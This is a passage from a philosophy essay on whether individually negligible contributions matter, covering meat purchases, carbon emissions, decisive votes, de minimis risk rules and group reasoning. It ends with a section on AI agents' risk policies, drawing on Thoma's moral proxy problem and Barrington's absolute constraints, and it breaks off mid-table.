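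Hedden answers that this describes only the short term. Lower profits this year leave ranchers with less money to spend on cattle next year. Some may switch to sheep, and fewer people will enter the business. One purchase is very unlikely to change any of these decisions, but a decision to stop raising cattle affects many animals.

Economists can estimate the long-term response without following any single purchase. If people want less meat, its price falls, which leads farmers to produce less and other people to eat more. The share of the original reduction that reaches production is

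supply elasticity ÷ (supply elasticity + demand elasticity),

where an elasticity is the percentage by which a quantity changes when the price changes by 1%, ignoring minus signs. If supply changes by 1.5% and demand by 0.5%, the share is 1.5 ÷ 2, or 75%. The agricultural economists Bailey Norwood and Jayson Lusk used estimates of this kind in their 2011 book *Compassion, by the Pound*. They found that giving up a pound of meat eventually reduces production by about 0.76 pounds for chicken, 0.74 for pork and 0.68 for beef. For eggs the figure was 0.91 of an egg, and for milk 0.56 of a pound.

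These estimates come from data on whole markets, so they show what happens on average when demand changes a lot. They apply to a single purchase only if the buyer has no reason to think that the purchase falls between thresholds. Hedden and Budolfson disagree about whether buyers have such a reason. The estimates also vary with how long farmers have to adjust. *Act Consequentialism and Inefficacy* (2016) reviews the evidence and concludes that a person's purchases probably don't directly make a difference. That is compatible with Norwood and Lusk's figures, because a purchase that probably makes no difference can still have a substantial expected effect.

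Chappell gives a further reason to doubt that buyers know they are far from a threshold. In *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020), he points out that Budolfson's argument needs total consumption to be predictable, but someone considering giving up meat for moral reasons should take seriously the possibility that many others will soon do the same. In *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020), he says that if no realistic number of people could get past the buffers by changing their habits, consequentialists have no reason to give up meat as a group either, so the verdict is the same for the individual and the group.

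Budolfson imagines a society of utilitarians in which factory farmers deliberately breed such a huge surplus that no single purchase can affect how many animals they raise. Act utilitarianism would then permit each person to buy meat because the farmers had caused even more suffering. Yet if everyone stopped buying it, the farms would presumably close. In the abstract of a talk advertised on Meetup, Budolfson accepts that realistic models may show that voting or buying often has a significant expected effect. He adds that the same models show that other votes and purchases have almost none, so expected effects can't vindicate consequentialism in every case.

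That is a fair objection to consequentialism as a general theory, but it does little to defend people who buy meat today. The best available figures suggest that farms cut production by most of any long-term fall in demand, and shoppers rarely know enough to think their own purchase is an exception. Buying a chicken therefore probably raises expected production by more than half a chicken. Hedden notes that if one chicken's suffering outweighs the pleasure of eating a hundred, even an expected effect of 0.01 of a chicken is enough to count against the purchase. The case is weaker for cattle on leased land, where permits may limit the size of the herd more than demand does.

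### Harms that emerge only from large totals

A supply chain can't absorb exhaust fumes. Budolfson says in *The Inefficacy Objection to Deontology* that even for the fuel itself, waste creates a much smaller buffer than it does for animal products. People who think a drive has no expected effect therefore need a different argument.

In *What's Wrong with Joyguzzling?*, Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong (2018) argue that the dangers of climate change are emergent. In a passage that Vance quotes, they say that a larger quantity of oil feels slimy, but a molecule of oil doesn't cause part of that sensation. Similarly, they think large groups of greenhouse gas molecules make the climate more dangerous, but individual molecules don't cause part of the danger.

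Chappell's first reply, in *Emergence and Incremental Impact* (2020), was that if a large quantity of gas causes a harm, there is a smallest quantity that would have caused it, and the molecule that completes this quantity makes the difference. Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong could object that there is no such exact quantity, just as no particular grain makes a heap.

In *Emergence and Incremental Probability* (2022), Chappell gives a better answer in terms of probability. Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong accept that oil makes an engine part less likely to fail, but find it implausible that one molecule lowers the probability by 1 in 10^25. Chappell supposes that a large drop, containing 10^23 molecules, lowers it by at least 1 in 100. If we add the molecules one at a time, the changes must total a reduction of at least 1/100. Dividing this by 10^23 gives an average reduction of at least 1/10^25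 per molecule, so at least one molecule must lower the probability by that much.

The first molecule may do far less than the average, but then others must do more. This holds even if the probability of failure is vague. Whichever exact probabilities we choose, if the first and last differ by 1/100, the steps between them can't all be smaller than 1/10^25.

This answers the claim that no small contribution can raise the probability of harm. It doesn't show that a particular drive raises it by the average amount, because we might be at a point where a little more greenhouse gas does almost nothing, but we have good evidence that we aren't. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reported in 2021 that warming rises roughly in proportion to the total carbon dioxide people have emitted, by about 0.45°C for every trillion tonnes. Floods and crop failures need not increase so smoothly, but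 nobody knows of a gap in which the next few billion tonnes will do no harm.

### A threshold crossed slightly sooner

Budolfson makes another argument about emissions in a manuscript that Vance and Nefsky both quote. If your drive took the atmosphere past a catastrophic tipping point, the emissions of "an entire planet of other people" would have taken it past the same point almost immediately if you had stayed at home. The world emits roughly 40 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, or about 1,270 tonnes a second. A 25-mile drive that emits 14 kg would therefore bring the tipping point forward by about eleven millionths of a second.

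Broome has replied that the atmosphere is chaotic, so even a tiny difference in timing can change where a storm strikes or how severe it is. Nefsky answers that such changes are as likely to prevent a disaster as to cause one, so they cancel out in expected value. She thinks a better reply is that emissions may eventually peak and fall, and if a threshold lies exactly at the peak, one drive fewer would keep the world from crossing it. But she considers this coincidence very unlikely, and says that the expected harm of a drive might therefore be too small to outweigh the driver's pleasure.

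Nefsky is right that random changes in the weather cancel out, but crossing a threshold slightly sooner can still do harm. Suppose that crossing it causes an extra million deaths a year from then on, or about one every 32 seconds. A drive that brings the crossing forward by eleven millionths of a second then adds an expected 0.00000035 deaths by any later date, or one for every three million drives. In Norcross's example, an extra vegetarian likewise makes a difference by bringing forward every later cut in production.

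The coincidence at the peak may also matter more than Nefsky suggests. Carbon dioxide accumulates in the atmosphere, so the important question is how high the total will eventually go. A drive adds to that total unless other people later emit less because of it. The chance that this addition takes the total past a threshold is tiny, but the harm could affect billions of people. Budolfson's point about timing therefore doesn't show that the expected harm is zero, and we need estimates of its size.

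### Lives lost per tonne

The philosopher John Nolt made one of the first estimates in 2011. He put an average American's share of the relevant emissions at about one part in two billion, and supposed that climate change might seriously harm or kill as many as four billion people over about the next thousand years. On these figures, the average American is responsible for serious harm to one or two people. That result is a share of an assumed total, so it measures the difference one person makes only if harm rises in proportion to emissions.

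In 2012, Broome estimated that a normal lifetime's emissions in a rich country destroy a little over six months of healthy life. Broome (2021), in *How much harm does each of us do?*, used detailed statistical work by a group of economists and counted only the shortening of people's lives. He very tentatively estimates that an average American's emissions take away six or seven years of life in total if the world responds very weakly to climate change, and about half a year if it responds moderately strongly.

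Also in 2021, Daniel Bressler added deaths from heat and cold to DICE, a standard economic model of climate change, and calculated how many more people would die by 2100 if people emitted slightly more carbon dioxide in 2020. His central estimate was one death for every 4,434 tonnes, about what 3.5 average Americans emit in their lifetimes. That is 2.3 deaths per 10,000 tonnes, with a high estimate of 6.8 deaths and a low estimate of 1.7 lives saved, since warming also prevents deaths from cold. In 2023, Joshua Pearce and Richard Parncutt proposed a rule of thumb of one death per 1,000 tonnes of carbon burned, or about 3,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide. This is close to Bressler's figure, but it rests on a rough assumption that warming of 2°C would kill about a billion people, so it adds little independent support.

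Dividing these lifetime figures by Bressler's implied 1,270 tonnes per American gives a rough cost for the 14 kg drive.

| Estimate | Average American's lifetime emissions | One 14 kg drive |
|---|---|---|
| Nolt | Serious harm to one or two people | 4 to 8 hours of life, if each victim loses 40 years |
| Broome, very weak response | 6 or 7 years of life | About 40 minutes of life |
| Broome, moderately strong response | Half a year of life | About 3 minutes of life |
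| Bressler, central estimate | 0.29 deaths | 1 death per 310,000 drives |

A drive may do somewhat less harm than estimated, because when one driver buys less fuel, the price falls slightly and other people burn more. The estimates also omit different harms. For example, Bressler counts only temperature-related deaths before 2100, while Nolt includes people who suffer without dying.

The expected harm of a Sunday drive is therefore small but probably not close to zero, and it may not be small compared with the driver's pleasure. An afternoon's fun might be worth three minutes of a stranger's life, but it is hard to believe that it is worth forty when the driver could have enjoyed a walk instead. Sinnott-Armstrong could be right that some pleasure drives are permissible, but that would be because the benefit outweighs the harm, not because there is no harm.

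### One vote

Voters know more than shoppers do about how close they are to the point where one more vote or purchase would change the outcome. As Hedden points out, voters know the voting rule, and they know from polls roughly how many votes each candidate will get.

Even so, Barnett argues that the chance of casting a decisive vote is at least one divided by the number of citizens whenever the underdog has at least a 10% chance of winning. Suppose that a million other people will vote and that Daisy leads Donald in the polls. Barnett makes two assumptions:

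- **Narrow Upsets:** if Daisy fails to win a majority, there is at least a 50% chance that she finishes within ten percentage points of Donald.
- **Partial Unimodality:** Daisy is at least as likely to get exactly half of the votes as to get any particular smaller share.

If Donald has a 10% chance of winning, the first assumption implies at least a 5% chance that Daisy gets between 45% and 50% of the vote. There are about 50,000 vote totals in that range. By the second assumption, a tie is at least as likely as any of the others, so its probability is at least 5% ÷ 50,000, or 1 in 1,000,000. If the candidates are equally likely to win, the same reasoning gives a probability of at least 1 in 200,000.

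There is good evidence for Narrow Upsets. Barnett looked at US Senate races from 2010 to 2018 and found twelve in which the leader in the polls lost. In eleven of them, the loser came within ten points of winning.

Liron and Enoch (2023), in *The Case for Voting to Change the Outcomes Is Weaker*, accept the rest of the argument but question Partial Unimodality. Suppose polls give Daisy 52% but may have missed a group of voters who favour Donald. She will get about 52% if the pollsters have corrected for this and about 48% if they haven't. A graph of the likely results then has two peaks, with a tie in the dip between them. A terrorist attack just before the election could have the same effect, as could a religious leader who tells 4% of voters to switch sides. A close poll might also persuade a minority that rarely votes to turn out for Donald.

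These cases are plausible. Liron and Enoch cite evidence that some polls before the 2016 US presidential election included too few white voters without college degrees, and that some voters moved to Donald Trump late in the campaign. They don't estimate how often such dips occur, and say that only more empirical research can settle the matter.

The effect of a dip depends on its depth. Suppose the two hills are bell curves, one centred on 52% and the other on 48%, each with a standard deviation of one percentage point. With a million other voters, the probability of a tie is then about 1 in 185,000, whichever hill is more likely. That is more than five times what Barnett needs, even though Partial Unimodality is false. If the standard deviation is only half a point, the probability falls to about 1 in 37 million. But a voter would need remarkably accurate polls to predict the result that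 precisely, even if they knew which hill it was on. Liron and Enoch have therefore found a gap in Barnett's proof, but his conclusion could still hold for most elections with such a dip.

The conclusion doesn't apply to elections whose result is a foregone conclusion. Ord's similar argument, which also assumes a single peak, gives a lower bound that shrinks as the underdog's chance of winning falls. In *A new argument for estimating the probability*, the statistician Andrew Gelman writes that 15 to 20 million Californians can be expected to vote in a presidential election, and that the chance of a tie there is far below 1 in 20 million. Even a tie in California would probably not matter, because a Democrat who did so badly there would almost certainly have lost the national election.

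Gelman, Nate Silver and Aaron Edlin used state forecasts from a week before the 2008 presidential election to estimate the chance that one vote would decide it. For each state, they multiplied the chance that its electoral votes would be needed by the chance that, in that case, the state's vote would be tied. They put the chance at about 1 in 60 million for the average American voter and about 1 in 10 million for a voter in New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire or Colorado.

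With about 300 million Americans and Barnett's correction for ties, the average vote was worth 2.5 times the average benefit per person of electing the better candidate. In the four closest states, it was worth 15 times that benefit. If voting costs someone $20 of their time, the average vote was worthwhile if that benefit was more than $8 per person. In those four states, the benefit only had to be more than about $1.33 per person.

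These figures assume that the voter knows which candidate is better. Someone who is only 60% sure, and thinks the wrong choice would do as much harm as the right one would do good, should count only a fifth of the benefit. Chappell says in *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* that people often confuse this doubt with inefficacy, although it would apply equally to someone whose vote was certain to decide the election.

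For a well-informed voter in a close election with a lot at stake, the expected effect of voting is large enough to justify the trip to the polling station. In a safe state, a vote's expected effect on who becomes president can be close to zero, although the same ballot may include a much more competitive local race.

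## Whether risks should be judged one act at a time or added up

Anyone who ignores risks below a certain size has to decide whether to judge each risk separately or add them up. A one-in-a-million risk of death is below many thresholds, but if ten million people run it, about ten of them will probably die. People who count every chance in full don't face this decision, because the expected deaths come to the same total however the risks are grouped. With a threshold, the grouping matters because each risk can be far below the threshold while the total is far above it.

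### A thousand towns

Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, begin by arguing that no single threshold for ignoring a risk could suit every situation, because a sensible threshold has to depend on how many people face the risk. In a village of 100 people, a 1 in 10,000 lifetime risk of death would probably kill nobody, so ignoring it might not seem absurd. In a world of 10^20 people, even a one-in-a-trillion risk would kill about 100 million.

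But that number depends on who is deciding. Suppose a lifetime risk of one in a million counts as negligible if it falls on no more than 10,000 people. A new chemical carries this risk, and a thousand towns, each with 10,000 people, have to decide whether to allow it.

| | One town | All 1,000 towns |
|---|---|---|
| People at risk | 10,000 | 10 million |
| Expected deaths | 0.01 | 10 |
| Chance that at least one person dies | About 1% | More than 99.99% |
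| Verdict under the rule | Negligible | Not negligible |

If each council follows the rule and allows the chemical, somebody will almost certainly die. Lundgren and Stefánsson think this defeats the purpose of a de minimis rule, which is to let people ignore risks that almost certainly make no difference. So it seems people should apply the rule to the whole population.

Adding up all the risks is very hard. A national regulator who considers only today's ten million residents leaves out people exposed to the chemical later and the effects of other chemicals. A thousand substances that each cause 0.01 expected deaths across the country are together as deadly as the one substance in the thousand towns. The regulator would therefore have to predict which substances future regulators will allow. Lundgren and Stefánsson conclude that nobody with limited information could use the rule in this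 way. The rule would also lose its main practical attraction, which is saving the effort of studying small risks. And if regulators can choose between the local and the national view, the rule has contradictory implications for the same chemical.

The objection to the local view seems decisive. The objection to the global view is weaker, because a regulator can limit a total without predicting it exactly. If a country is willing to accept one expected death a year from food additives, and will never have more than 10,000 additives, it can allow each of them a ten-thousandth of an expected death a year. *Dealing with Uncertainty About Risk in Risk Management*, a chapter published by the US National Academies, similarly advises that the definition of a de minimis risk should allow for multiple sources of risk. A rule like this is easy to apply. But it works because someone has already considered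 the total, so it doesn't support the idea that a small enough risk is unimportant.

Aven and Seif (2022), in *On the foundation and use of the de minimis principle*, defend the principle as a "meaningful and useful perspective for handling risk in practice". They note that the debate has mostly treated risk as a matter of probability, and they also consider approaches that emphasise uncertainty. Under such an approach, a regulator might ignore a risk only when there is strong evidence that it is small.

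Lundgren and Stefánsson had anticipated this response. If a rule sets different thresholds for different levels of knowledge, the same dilemma arises at every level that has a threshold. Even with perfect evidence about the chemical, about ten people would still die. In *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?*, Stefánsson and Lundgren (2022) replied to Aven and Seif by clarifying their own argument that problems arise whether people apply the principle locally or globally. Better evidence helps when a probability is little more than a guess, but it doesn't correct the towns' mistake, because each town still leaves the others out of its calculation.

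### An asteroid that nobody tries to stop

The towns could at least let a national regulator decide for them, but in a case that Kosonen describes, nobody is in charge. An asteroid will almost certainly hit Earth. Many people each control a defence system that has only a tiny chance of stopping it, and using a system has a small cost. If enough of them try, one will probably succeed.

Suppose there are 100,000 systems, each with an independent 1 in 20,000 chance of stopping an asteroid, and that their operators all ignore chances below 1 in 10,000. If they all tried, the probability that at least one would succeed is 1 − (1 − 1/20,000)^100,000, or about 99.3%. But nobody tries, and the asteroid hits, because each operator would certainly lose something by trying and treats the chance of making a difference as negligible.

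Parfit called this kind of situation an Each-We Dilemma. If each of us does what a theory says is better, we together do worse by the theory's own standards. The operators all want to save the planet and all accept the same theory, so their interests don't conflict.

Operators who count small chances in full avoid the disaster. With eight billion lives at stake, the first attempt saves an expected 400,000 people. Later attempts save fewer in expectation, because an earlier one may already have succeeded, but even the last saves about 2,700.

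Kosonen applies the same reasoning to charity. A $10,000 donation to AI safety might lower the probability of an AI-driven catastrophe by 1 in 10 billion, which a donor could dismiss as negligible. But a billion dollars from many donors might lower it by 1 in 100,000.

Kosonen says that people who ignore small probabilities can escape the dilemma only by considering whether the group has a non-negligible chance of making a difference. One way is for each person to choose a threshold low enough that such dilemmas don't arise. Another is to evaluate everyone's choices together, as if one person faced them all in sequence, and to ignore nothing if the total probability is above the threshold. Monton and Nicholas Smith had already proposed something similar for the choices one person makes over a lifetime.

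Adding people doesn't always raise the total chance of success. Even if a vast number of people pay Pascal's mugger, the chance that any of them receives the promised happy days is still tiny, because it depends entirely on whether he has magical powers. Each asteroid defence, by contrast, has its own separate chance of working. So the proposal doesn't commit people to paying muggers, which is a considerable advantage.

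Deciding who belongs to the group is harder. Suppose that asteroids threaten many inhabited planets and that each planet has one unreliable defence system. If the inhabitants of each planet consider only their own chance, nobody tries, and every planet is lost. If they all try, at least one planet will probably survive. To avoid losing every planet, people would have to consider what strangers in other galaxies are doing, even though those strangers can't affect them, and guess how many such strangers there are. Kosonen notes that if the group is large enough, people may rarely be able to ignore a small probability.

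### From the group's reason to one member's

Even if the 100,000 operators have an excellent reason to act as a group, it doesn't follow that any one of them has a reason to try. Kosonen lists several ways to argue that each operator does. Some philosophers hold that groups have reasons of their own and that members have a reason to do their part. Nefsky's theory might also apply, because each attempt could help to stop the asteroid, though Kosonen doubts that Nefsky would extend it to a case where each attempt might succeed whatever the others do. A rule consequentialist could appeal to a rule that every operator should try.

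Under evidential decision theory, you should choose the act with the best expected outcome given that you choose it, even if the act doesn't cause that outcome. If the other operators think very much as you do, your decision to try is evidence that they will try too. The probability that the asteroid misses, given that you try, may then be high. But this works only if the operators are similar enough, and the group might need people who reason quite differently.

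All these answers have trouble with an operator who knows that the other 99,999 will do nothing. The group could still almost certainly save the planet, but she knows it won't. If she has a reason to try, it must come from her own 1 in 20,000 chance of success. Someone who rounds this chance down to zero is asking her to make a sacrifice for nothing, whereas counting it in full explains why she should try without appealing to the group.

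The group's total therefore seems more useful as a check on rounding down than as a source of extra reasons. If every member's chance counts for nothing, it is hard to explain how the group's chance can count for so much. Kosonen similarly concludes that if it is plausible to count the group's probability, people can't use their own small chance as an excuse. If it isn't, rounding down leads groups to disaster, which is a good reason to doubt that people should do it.

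### Curing headaches a billion times

One person can also take the same small risk many times. Dougherty (2013), in *Aggregation, Beneficence and Chance*, argues that this repetition brings two beliefs most people hold into conflict. One is that you should save a person's life rather than cure any number of other people's headaches. The other is that you may expose someone to a minuscule risk of death for a small benefit to that same person, as when you drive a friend to the airport or serve a guest raw fish.

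Dougherty imagines someone who has swallowed poison and will get a headache and then die. You can bring only one of two antidotes. The reliable one is certain to save the victim but leaves the headache. The chancy one cures the headache too, except that it has a one-in-a-billion chance of doing nothing. The argument then goes as follows:

1. You may bring the chancy antidote to one victim.
2. If you may bring it to one victim, you may bring it to each of a long series of victims.
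3. If the series is long enough, it is almost certain that about one victim in every billion will die and that the rest will lose their headaches.
4. If it is wrong to bring about a certain pattern of benefits and deaths, it is also wrong to make that pattern almost certain.

Together these steps imply that you may cure 999,999,999 headaches instead of saving a life, which contradicts the first belief. Norcross had used similar cases in 1998 to argue that enough headaches can outweigh a death, but he relied on the transitivity of "better than", which many of his opponents reject when comparing outcomes. Dougherty's argument concerns only what people may do, so they can't dismiss it on that ground.

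The natural reply is to reject the second step and say that people may take a small risk occasionally but not too often. Parfit seems to suggest this when he says that we shouldn't ignore a small chance if people will take it very many times. Dougherty thinks this reply is mistaken when the risks are independent. Suppose you have left home and wonder whether you turned off the gas. Whether you should go back depends on today's risk and inconvenience, not on how often you failed to check last year.

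Some risks do depend on earlier acts. In another of Dougherty's cases, a small lifeboat will reach land much sooner than a large one, but it has a 1 in 100 million chance of sinking with one child on board, and each further child doubles the chance. If the highest risk we may accept is 1 in 30 million, we may put two children in the small boat but not a third. The antidotes differ because treating one victim doesn't make the next treatment more dangerous.

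Dougherty is right about independent risks, but Parfit's advice still makes sense for a decision that determines thousands of chances at once, like the choice of a reactor part. Adding up those chances gives the same verdict as judging each one separately, unless someone rounds the individual risks down. If the total convenience isn't worth the total risk, the average convenience isn't worth the average risk either.

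Dougherty doesn't say which of the two beliefs we should give up. People may misjudge the headaches because nobody can picture a billion people, and the lift to the airport because nobody has a feeling for a one-in-a-billion chance. But if we stopped taking everyday risks, we could never give anyone a lift, and few people could accept that. It seems more likely that enough small benefits can sometimes outweigh a life, at least when nobody knows in advance whose life it will be.

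### A year for one person or a minute for everyone

In his 2003 paper "Justifiability to Each Person", Parfit also used repetition to argue that small benefits add up. He argued against the claim that we ought to give one person another year of life rather than give any number of other people another minute each. A year contains about half a million minutes. Suppose a community has just over a million people, and we could benefit each of them once by giving that person an extra year instead of giving everyone else a minute.

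If we always choose the extra year, each person gains one year and misses a minute about a million times. A million minutes is about 1.9 years, so everyone ends up with nearly a year less than they could have had, even though each choice favoured the person with the most to gain.

Choices can be bad together without each one being wrong. Taking fifty painkillers in an hour is dangerous, but taking one may be sensible, because painkillers interact in the body. One person's extra year, however, doesn't make anyone else's minute more or less valuable, so if the millionth choice is a bad trade, the first is too.

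The argument is less conclusive for a single choice. In the full series, everyone who gives up minutes also gets a turn to gain a year, but in a single choice one person gains a year and a million others each lose a minute. Someone who compares people's claims one at a time can say that this difference matters, because losing a minute gives anyone a weaker complaint than missing out on a year. Each person could still complain about a policy that costs them most of a year overall.

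### What each person could object to

Contractualists, who ask which principles nobody could reasonably reject, often compare claims in this way. T. M. Scanlon's best-known example is a worker in a television studio who is in agony from the shocks of electric cables. Turning off the power would make billions of viewers miss the climax of a World Cup final. Scanlon thinks we should turn it off, because no viewer has a complaint nearly as strong as the worker's.

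Comparing complaints is harder when nobody knows who will suffer. On the *ex ante* approach, complaints depend on each person's prospects before the event. Everyone who receives the chancy antidote has a one-in-a-billion risk of death and an excellent chance of relief from a headache. If that risk is worth taking for each of them, nobody has grounds to object, although somebody will probably die if enough people take the antidote. On the *ex post* approach, complaints depend on what actually happens. The person who dies has lost their life, while everyone else has gained only relief from a headache.

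The *ex post* approach explains why a large number of tiny risks can be so serious, but it may forbid too much. If people give enough lifts to the airport, a passenger will eventually be killed, and no other passenger could object as strongly to losing the time a lift saves. The *ex ante* approach allows the lifts. It also explains why we should save a known person instead of curing a billion headaches, since leaving that person to die was never in their interest.

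Dougherty asks why the victim should care that the act was once likely to turn out well. A contractualist can reply that we have to justify an act when we decide to do it, and at that point we can offer people only their prospects. Dougherty also objects with a case in which a billion people have swallowed the poison and a roulette wheel will distribute vials of antidote among them at random. You can make either a billion vials that save lives but don't cure the headaches, or one fewer that do both. Choosing the vials that do both gives each person a one-in-a-billion risk of getting none, which may be worth accepting to avoid the headaches. But it also guarantees that one person will die, and Dougherty thinks this choice is clearly wrong.

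That intuition is strong, but the choice resembles giving the chancy antidote to a billion people. Each of them also faces a one-in-a-billion risk, and the expected total is also one death, though there is about a 37% chance that nobody dies. It would be odd if that chance alone distinguished the two cases, particularly since it is close to zero when ten billion people are treated.

James Lenman gives a different reason to distinguish between such cases. He thinks imposing a risk can be permissible if we can still take reasonable safety precautions while pursuing its purpose. A driver can drive carefully and still reach the airport, but a lottery that must have a loser leaves no room for precautions. This seems to explain what is disturbing about the wheel better than the total number of deaths does.

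These arguments justify pollution less well than they justify giving someone a lift. People who live near a smokestack may gain nothing from it, so the risk may not be in their interest even before the event. A contractualist can also add up the risks that many acts impose on one person. If a thousand factories each give every resident a one-in-a-million risk of death, a principle that lets them all pollute exposes every resident to a risk of about 1 in 1,000, and each resident has a much stronger complaint against that principle than against any one factory.

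This approach doesn't add up risks across different people. Each resident has the same complaint whether the factories endanger ten people or ten million, although the expected number of deaths is 0.01 in the first case and 10,000 in the second. Many people will think that a regulator should care about that difference.

### One trip or forty thousand

Adding up one person's risks can also change what that person wants to do. In 1978, when few Americans wore seat belts, the psychologists Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein tested this in *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage*. They suspected that drivers ignored the danger because it was so small on any one trip. In an earlier farm-management game, players had been less willing to insure against unlikely losses than likely ones, even when the expected loss was the same. Only 33% insured against a 1 in 500 chance of losing $247,500, while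 73% insured against a 1 in 4 chance of losing $1,980.

The seat-belt researchers recruited 79 people, mostly students, through a University of Oregon newspaper and randomly divided them into two groups. They told one group the risks of a single car trip and the other the risks of 40,000 trips, roughly the number an American takes in fifty years.

| | Single trip | 40,000 trips |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a fatal accident | 1 in 3.5 million | About 1 in 100 |
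| Chance of a disabling injury | 1 in 100,000 | About 1 in 3 |
| Expected the information to change their belt use | 4 of 41 people | 39%, who expected to wear belts more |
| Favoured a law requiring belts or air bags | 54% | 78% |

The groups also read different advice, which makes the result less clear. The single-trip group read that wearing a belt was "just not necessary", while the lifetime group read that it was quite important. Some people may have responded to the advice rather than the numbers. The study also measured what people said they would do, and Slovic and colleagues warned that the effect might not last.

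In a larger test, Schwalm and Slovic (1982), in *Development and Test of a Motivational Approach and Materials*, assigned 285 people to eight groups, some of which saw or heard messages about the lifetime risk. Of the people who received both the television and radio versions, 31% reported wearing belts more often afterwards, compared with 6% of those who received no message and 9% of those who saw an ordinary seat-belt advertisement. The researchers also observed belt use directly and found that it rose dramatically during the study, but they couldn't attribute the rise to any particular message and suspected that the experiment itself had affected people's behaviour. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1985) went further than the evidence allowed when they wrote, in *Behavioral Decision Theory Perspectives on Protective Behavior*, that these messages could increase actual belt use.

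There is better evidence that describing risks over a longer period can change decisions. A flood with a 1 in 100 chance of happening each year has a 22% chance of happening at least once in 25 years, and laboratory studies found that describing risks this way made people more willing to buy insurance. *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events* (Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther, 2020) tested whether this effect would fade once people had lived through many years without a disaster. In six experiments with high stakes and real incentives, the effect was just as large when people decided repeatedly and saw the results. People also became less sensitive to the size of a probability when it covered a longer period.

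This is a reason to distrust the feeling that a small risk doesn't matter, since the feeling can change when the risk hasn't. But the lifetime description isn't necessarily the accurate one. It makes the danger look large and leaves out the trouble of fastening a belt 40,000 times.

A fair comparison adds up the burden of a precaution as well as its benefit. Suppose that fastening a seat belt takes five seconds and halves the chance of a fatal accident, and that a driver who avoids such an accident lives another forty years on average. On a single trip, the driver spends five seconds to gain about three minutes of expected life. Over 40,000 trips, the driver spends about 56 hours to gain about 83 days. The time gained is about 36 times the time spent in both cases, so a driver who thinks the belt is worthwhile over a lifetime but not on a single trip has made a mistake.

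The same arithmetic can show that someone is wrong to ignore a small risk to other people, but it can't settle how to weigh one person's death against many people's convenience. A driver who buckles up bears the inconvenience and gets the benefit, while a factory owner who cleans up a smokestack pays so that strangers can live longer. What drivers choose for themselves is therefore poor evidence of what the owner owes those strangers.

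## What follows for AI agents that each add a negligible risk

A driver decides whether to take a small risk on one trip, but a company that makes self-driving cars decides in advance how all its cars will handle that risk. This leads to what the philosopher Johanna Thoma, in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* (2022), calls the moral proxy problem: when a machine decides on people's behalf, it may be unclear whose decision it is making. The machine could stand in for one user, who faces one choice at a time, or for a designer or regulator, who settles thousands of similar choices at once.

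### One rescue or a hundred

Thoma imagines an automated rescue centre that can send a team to only one of two accidents. At the first, the team is certain to save one person. At the second, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and a 50% chance of saving nobody. Going to the second accident saves more lives in expectation, 1.5 instead of one. But she thinks many people would choose the first to be sure of saving somebody, and that this is neither irrational nor immoral. They would be risk averse, meaning willing to accept a lower expected benefit for a smaller chance of a bad result.

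Now suppose that a designer must choose one rule for a hundred such emergencies, and that their outcomes are independent.

| | Always the first accident | Always the second accident |
|---|---|---|
| Expected lives saved | 100 | 150 |
| Chance of saving fewer than 100 | 0 | About 1 in 2,300 |

The cautious choice looks reasonable in one emergency, but as a policy it is almost certain to save fewer people. Thoma gives a similar example of a self-driving car that has a 0.3% chance of killing a pedestrian if it stays in its lane and a 0.1% chance of killing two people in another car if it changes lanes. Many drivers would stay in lane to rule out killing two people. Over 100,000 such situations, staying in lane would kill about 300 people and changing lanes about 200.

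Repeating the choice doesn't always make the answer so clear. Thoma also considers a version of the rescue in which the chance of saving three people is only 34%, for an expected 1.02 people saved. A designer who always chose the second accident would still have about a 46% chance of saving fewer than a hundred people in a hundred emergencies. That chance would fall below 0.5% only after more than 30,000 emergencies. A designer whose machines face only a few hundred such choices may therefore have nearly as much reason for caution as a single user.

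Designers usually score how good each outcome is and train an agent to maximise the expected score. This makes the agent risk neutral, so it goes to the second accident. Thoma points out that the standard method therefore tacitly adopts the designer's point of view. She doesn't say whether it should, and in a shorter article for the London School of Economics she writes that the answer isn't obvious and may vary with the context.

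Her main argument for the user's point of view is that reasonable people disagree about how much risk to take, and a company or government that imposes one attitude on everyone overrides that disagreement. Users also decide to deploy the machine and may have to live with the memory of what it did. On the other side, designers determine thousands of choices, and they would have to disregard deaths they can foresee to copy a user's caution. But if they follow their own point of view, they take control of decisions that individuals used to make.

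Sharing responsibility between users and designers doesn't solve the problem, because the machine still needs one rule. A common driving style might be in every user's interest if it prevented traffic jams, but the designer can't say the same of the risk-neutral rule. The emergencies are independent, so adopting the rule everywhere doesn't improve the odds in any one of them, and a risk-averse user gains nothing by accepting it.

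The case for deferring to users seems weaker when other people bear the risk. Suppose you will be one of the four people the team could save, and are equally likely to be any of them. Your chance of rescue is 1/4 if the team goes to the first accident and 3/4 × 1/2 = 3/8 if it goes to the second. However cautious you are, you should want it to go to the second. Thoma doesn't make this argument, but if it is right, a user's aversion to saving nobody should probably have little influence on what happens to strangers. The argument doesn't apply to an agent that invests the user's own savings, because the user bears that risk.

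### A search that might save one life in a million

Suppose AI agents renew prescriptions for a pharmacy chain. Before approving one, an agent can spend ten seconds rechecking the patient's records for a dangerous combination of drugs. Other safeguards catch nearly all of these combinations, so the recheck has only a one-in-a-million chance of preventing a death. May the agent skip it?

A pharmacist who renewed 10,000 prescriptions a year without the search would cause one death a century on average. If copies of the agent renew a million prescriptions a day, skipping the search would cause an average of one death a day. But the case for searching holds even for a single prescription. If a patient who dies loses twenty years, each search adds about ten and a half minutes of expected life for a ten-second delay.

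In *Absolutist AI*, Barrington (2023) proposes a different kind of rule for AI systems, an absolute constraint such as a ban on killing people however much good it would do. The main reason is that an AI system that wants to kill millions of people is much more likely to have the wrong goals than to have found a good reason.

Absolute constraints have a well-known difficulty with risk. If they forbid only acts that are certain to kill, they permit far too much. If they forbid every risk of killing, nobody may drive to the supermarket. Barrington's solution has three steps:

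1. For each act, work out the expected wrong, which is the seriousness of each possible violation of a duty multiplied by its probability.
2. Round the result to the nearest multiple of some unit, which can vary with the context.
3. Choose the act with the smallest rounded wrong, and break ties by ordinary expected value, without rounding.

For illustration, let the unit be a thousandth of a killing, so that anything below 0.0005 rounds to zero.

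| Risk | Expected killings | After rounding |
|---|---|---|
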